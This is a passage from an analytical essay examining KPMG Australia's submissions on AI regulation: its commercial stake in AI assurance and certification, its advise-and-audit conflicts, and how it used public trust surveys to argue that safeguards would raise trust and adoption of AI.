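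This does not show that KPMG Australia's audit was lax. BSI described it as detailed, and the firm had a team working on it from February 2024. But the new standard only sets out how certifiers are supposed to work, which is not evidence that their certificates are reliable. Better evidence would come from sending two certifiers to the same company and comparing their findings, or from checking whether certified companies have fewer AI incidents than similar companies without a certificate.

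### What KPMG stood to gain

KPMG sells much of what it recommended in its submissions. *Trusted AI ISO Certification* (2026), a KPMG Australia sales fact sheet, lists "end-to-end support" for clients seeking the certificate, comparison of their practices with the EU AI Act, and tests of their controls. The firm also offers "ethical assurance" that a client's use of AI is ethically sound and "is perceived as trustworthy in the marketplace". Being ethically sound is different from being perceived as trustworthy, and a client might care more about the perception. *Helping organisations build confidence in AI*, the web page for KPMG's AI assurance services, also lists business strategy, the installation of security tools and help with regulatory compliance. KPMG's assurance services therefore include both building a client's controls and testing them.

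KPMG Australia also encourages demand for AI assurance. Its guide for company leaders, *Trusted AI governance* (2026), advises regular external audits and presents hiring an independent expert in AI governance as good practice.

The purchasing proposal would have helped KPMG most directly, because the firm sells AI tools as well as advice and was about to become one of the first suppliers to qualify. John Munnelly, who signed the submission, called ISO/IEC 42001 "the new gold standard for AI certification" in BSI's announcement that same month. Other suppliers would have had a reason to seek the certificate, and perhaps to pay KPMG for help. The fact sheet now presents the firm's certification as a reason to hire it. KPMG disclosed in the submission that it was working towards certification, but not beside the recommendation.

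In KPMG's defence, auditors know how audits fail, and a government that ignored everyone with a commercial interest would lose most of the available expertise. KPMG had also just been through an AI audit, which few other respondents could claim. It did not ask for third-party assessment in every case. In 2023 it suggested independent audits only where risks to people might be high, and in 2024 it left the choice of assessor to the government. Some of its proposals would have added to its own duties as a developer and deployer of AI.

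The weakness is that the same firm can provide both advice and assurance. If KPMG designs a client's AI controls and later tests them, it is assessing its own work. The certifier DQS states that it does not design or implement the management systems it certifies. Article 31 of the EU AI Act, which KPMG cited, bars notified bodies from consultancy that might compromise their independence. A similar Australian rule could have forced KPMG to choose between advising a client and assessing it. KPMG Australia mentioned that notified bodies must be independent of the developers they assess, but it did not ask for such a rule in Australia in any of the 30 recommendations in its two submissions.

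## The trust surveys as evidence

KPMG's evidence that regulation and assurance would benefit Australia came mainly from its university partners' trust surveys. Both submissions relied on a study of more than 17,000 people in 17 countries, which Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2023) summarised country by country in *Trust in artificial intelligence*. KPMG used it to argue that people distrust AI, that better safeguards would reduce that distrust, and that more people would then use AI. The surveys are good evidence of distrust but much weaker evidence for the other two claims.

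### Who ran the surveys, and how

Researchers at the University of Queensland designed the 2023 study, collected and analysed the data, and wrote the report. KPMG Australia supplied advisers, including James Mabbott and Richard Boele, who both signed the firm's submission later that year. The university's web page about the research, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, lists one of the study's five authors, Ali Akbari, as a KPMG adviser.

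An Australian government grant and a grant for the KPMG Chair in Organisational Trust, a professorship held by the lead author, Nicole Gillespie, funded the surveys. Neither submission mentions the chair, though both present the surveys as joint work. The researchers did publish results awkward for a large firm, such as the finding that 41% of Australians had little or no confidence in commercial organisations to develop and govern AI.

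The samples were nationally representative, with about 1,000 people per country on average, so each national percentage has a margin of error of roughly three points. An earlier Australian survey, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis, 2020), gives more detail on the method. It sampled 2,575 people from a research panel, matched to the population on age, gender and state. Because people who join panels may be unusually comfortable with technology, the researchers checked how many had downloaded COVIDSafe, the government's contact-tracing app. The share was within one percentage point of that in a separate university survey.

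Lockey and colleagues measured trust by asking people how willing they were to rely on information from an AI system and to share information with one. Respondents answered on a seven-point scale, and "somewhat willing" counted as willing. The researchers did not observe whether people did what they said they were willing to do.

The 2023 study's data are also older than its date suggests. According to a note on the Brazilian results, the fieldwork there took place before the country's October 2022 election, and ChatGPT came out at the end of November. When KPMG cited the study again in October 2024, the answers were about two years old, and many respondents had probably used a chatbot for the first time since giving them.

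### What KPMG took from them

KPMG Australia's 2023 submission matched survey results to specific requests:

| Result KPMG cited | Whose answers | Australian result in the 2023 study | What KPMG asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in five think current safeguards are sufficient | 17 countries | 35% | Stronger, better publicised regulation |
| 71% think AI regulation is necessary | 17 countries | 70% | Rules that build on existing laws |
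| 66% want government regulation; 42% favour industry self-regulation | Australia | 72% for government or existing regulators | More than self-regulation |
| 82% want to know more about AI | 17 countries | 65% | Public education campaigns |
| 75% would be more willing to trust AI with assurance in place | 17 countries | Not in the country summary | Certification and conformity assessment |

KPMG wrote "people" for the international results and "Australians" for the national ones. The wording is accurate, but the distinction is easy to miss in a submission about Australian law. It hardly matters for the two results on regulation, but it matters more for education, where KPMG Australia saw "a strong need and appetite". Australians did report more need than average, since 59% said they had a low understanding of AI, compared with about half across all countries. But only the Japanese were less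 interested in learning more.

KPMG's model for public education was Finland. More than 850,000 people had completed its free online course, *Elements of AI*. The firm hoped that campaigns in Australia would increase trust as well as awareness. Finland is a strange example for that purpose, because Finns were among the best informed in the 2023 study but the least trusting of all 17 nationalities, with only 16% willing to trust AI. Other differences between countries could explain this, and Finns might have trusted AI even less without the course. Within the survey as a whole, according to KPMG, people who understood AI better were more likely to trust it.

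The 66% figure seems to come from the wrong survey. KPMG's footnote cites the 2023 study, but 66% is the share of Australians who wanted government oversight in Lockey and colleagues' 2020 survey. The equivalent in the 2023 study was 72%, so the apparent mistake made KPMG's case look slightly weaker than it was. The 66% for government regulation and the 42% for industry regulation add up to more than 100% because respondents could support more than one kind.

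KPMG Australia relied most on the 75% figure. It cited the figure in 2023 when suggesting that Australia consider the EU's conformity assessments, and again in 2024 as its reason for supporting guardrail 10, which would have made such assessments compulsory. Both times it wrote that assurance mechanisms "are shown to create trust", which is a stronger claim than the survey supports.

### The argument in four steps

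KPMG did not set out its reasoning formally, but it amounts to this:

1. Many people do not trust AI.
2. They would trust it more if regulation and assurance were stronger.
3. People who trust AI are more likely to use it, and wider use brings economic and social benefits.
4. The government should therefore strengthen regulation and assurance.

In the 2023 study, 34% of Australians were willing to trust AI and the rest were unwilling or unsure. However, people who are unwilling to trust AI do not necessarily oppose it. Monash University's *Aussies supportive, but sketchy, about role of AI in society* describes a separate survey of more than 2,000 Australian adults, in which around two-thirds supported the development of AI and 12% opposed it. A Monash research institute commissioned that survey, according to GovTech Review's *Research explores Australian public attitudes towards AI* (2020).

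In the same year, Lockey and colleagues found that 42% of Australians accepted AI, 16% approved of it and 7% embraced it. The total, 65%, is close to Monash's two-thirds, even though only 31% were willing to trust AI systems in general. A government that heard only the 31% figure might think the public was much more hostile to AI than it was.

### Would safeguards raise trust?

KPMG had two kinds of evidence that assurance mechanisms would increase people's trust in AI. One was people's own predictions in the 2023 study, where three-quarters of respondents said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had mechanisms such as accuracy monitoring, a code of conduct, an independent ethics board, transparency standards, or an ethics certification.

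It is easy to agree that assurance mechanisms would make you more willing to trust AI, and hard to think of a reason to disagree. Someone who moves from "completely unwilling" to "unwilling" has become more willing to trust AI, but still won't use it. The mechanisms also differ greatly. A company can quickly write its own code of conduct, while an independent ethics board might stop a product from being sold. A result for assurance in general cannot show whether people would respond to a conformity assessment, or whether they would care if the developer had carried it out itself.

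An experiment could test this directly. Researchers could invite people to apply for real jobs through an AI hiring tool, and randomly tell some that an independent auditor had tested the tool, others that its developer had, and the rest nothing. If the groups submitted their CVs at the same rate, the assurance would have had no practical effect on trust, whatever people said in surveys. A difference between the first two groups would also help a government decide who should do the testing.

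KPMG's other evidence was a statistical model of what drives trust. The University of Queensland team grouped the influences into four pathways:

- institutional: whether people think laws and safeguards make AI safe, and whether they have confidence in the governments and companies that develop, use and govern it;
- motivational: the benefits people expect;
- uncertainty reduction: their concerns about risks;
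- knowledge: their understanding of AI and their skill with digital technology.

The institutional pathway had the strongest influence on trust, followed by the motivational one. KPMG Australia cited this "strong relationship" as a reason to strengthen the law and communicate it better. iTnews' *Better regulation needed to drive trust in AI* went further, reporting that low trust was "driven largely" by a perceived lack of safeguards.

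Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey also concluded from their 2020 results, in *Australians have low trust in artificial intelligence and want it to be better regulated*, that stronger regulation could improve public trust. This is a causal claim, but the model compares survey answers and can't show which attitude came first. People who already like AI may assume that the law has it under control. Others may trust both AI and its regulators because they trust institutions in general, so a new AI law might not change their view of either.

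The model measures what people believe about the law, which few of them will have read. A strict AI Act might not change trust if nobody noticed it, and a government could raise trust without changing the law by advertising the protections that already exist. KPMG asked for both better laws and more public education about existing ones, but the model does not separate their effects.

The Queensland team compared survey results from 2020 and 2022 in Australia, Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. Trust in AI rose in all five countries, but people's views on whether the safeguards were adequate did not change. In Australia, about 35% thought them sufficient in both surveys. So trust can grow without any improvement in how people see the law, perhaps because they become more familiar with AI. Trust might have risen further with better safeguards, but the results count against KPMG's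 warning that without appropriate legal frameworks "a lack of trust in AI will persist", at least if that means trust cannot improve until the law does.

### Use without trust

The next survey in the series covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to IT-Online. By then Gillespie and Steve Lockey had moved to the University of Melbourne, still in partnership with KPMG. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) reported in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* that half of Australians used AI regularly. But only 36% were willing to trust it, according to KPMG's summary of the Australian results, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This was two percentage points more than in 2022, a change small enough to be due to chance.

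People do not need to trust AI to adopt it. At least 14% of Australians use AI regularly but are not willing to trust it. That is more than a quarter of regular users, even assuming that everyone willing to trust AI also uses it regularly. The true share is probably higher, because some people who trust AI will have no use for it.

The 2023 study already contained signs that countries with less trust in AI do not always use it less. Estonians were less willing to trust AI than Australians (26% against 34%), but more of them accepted it and more used common applications that contain it. Finns, despite their distrust, also used these applications slightly more than Australians did. But trust, acceptance and use were all high in China and Brazil, so trust may well help adoption. The study's model treats trust as central to whether people accept AI.

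People use AI they don't trust for ordinary reasons. They can have a chatbot draft an email without relying on it much, because they can check every line. Some use AI because their employer expects it, and others don't realise they are using it. In 2020, 59% of Australian social media users did not know that the apps contained AI. Trust may matter more when mistakes could do serious harm, such as when people decide whether to follow an AI system's medical advice or upload their bank records. If so, KPMG's argument could still hold for those uses, but the surveys' questions about trust and use are too general to show that it does.

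In many high-risk settings, the people at risk do not choose whether to use AI. If a retailer ranks job applicants with a hiring tool, an applicant who distrusts the tool can only look for work elsewhere. Adoption depends on whether the retailer trusts it, and a survey of the general public provides little evidence of that. It would be more useful to ask businesses whether uncertainty about the law, or about the quality of AI products, had stopped them from buying.

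Widespread use without trust arguably strengthens the case for regulation, though for a different reason. If people avoided AI until they trusted it, their caution would partly protect them. Since they use it anyway, or have it used on them, they need protection from harm whether or not that protection increases adoption. KPMG also made this argument in its 2023 passages on human rights and biased algorithms, and the argument does not depend on the surveys.

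### Trust and trustworthiness

Higher trust is good only if the systems deserve it. Suppose the hiring tool is biased, but its maker has an impressive certificate that does not cover bias. More people might apply through the tool and fewer might challenge the results, which would look like success in a survey.

Lockey and colleagues wrote that AI systems would have to prove worthy of trust to be widely adopted. They asked separately whether people saw AI as competent and whether they saw it as designed with integrity, and Australians were more convinced of its competence. But these answers are still perceptions, and a public survey cannot show whether a particular system is fair or accurate.

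The same problem affects the case for education. If a campaign taught people how often chatbots invent facts, some would rightly trust them less. A better target for both education and assurance would be accurate trust, with people relying on good systems and avoiding bad ones. Researchers could measure this by showing people systems of known quality, with and without a certificate, and recording whether the certificate helped them tell good systems from bad.

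### What the public wants from government

The surveys show that Australians want AI to be regulated. The share who thought regulation necessary rose from 70% in 2022 to 77% in the 2025 survey, too large a rise to be sampling error if each sample had about 1,000 people. In 2020, however, 96% of Australians said they expected AI to be regulated. Opinion is unlikely to have fallen by 26 points in two years, so the gap probably reflects a difference in how the questions were worded.

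Public demand is a legitimate reason for a government to act, even if regulation would not increase trust or adoption. But that demand does not show how much regulation people would accept if it made products more expensive or delayed them.

It is also unclear why the government should require assurance. Lockey and colleagues concluded from their 2020 survey that organisations could "directly build trust" by adopting assurance mechanisms themselves. If certificates won customers, companies would have reason to pay for them without a law. The best reply is that customers can't easily tell a rigorous certificate from a worthless one, so careful companies might get no reward for the extra expense. A common standard, perhaps with legal force, could fix that. The 75% result is consistent with either approach.

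The surveys also don't favour the kind of law that KPMG came to support. Mabbott told iTnews in 2023 that people expected an independent AI regulator, and 72% of Australians supported one. But the same share supported regulation by the government or existing regulators. On that point, the government's December 2025 plan to rely on existing regulators fits public opinion about as well as the lead regulator that KPMG wanted. The plan fits less well with the finding that only 35% of Australians thought current laws and safeguards were enough, because it added no new general duties for high-risk AI.
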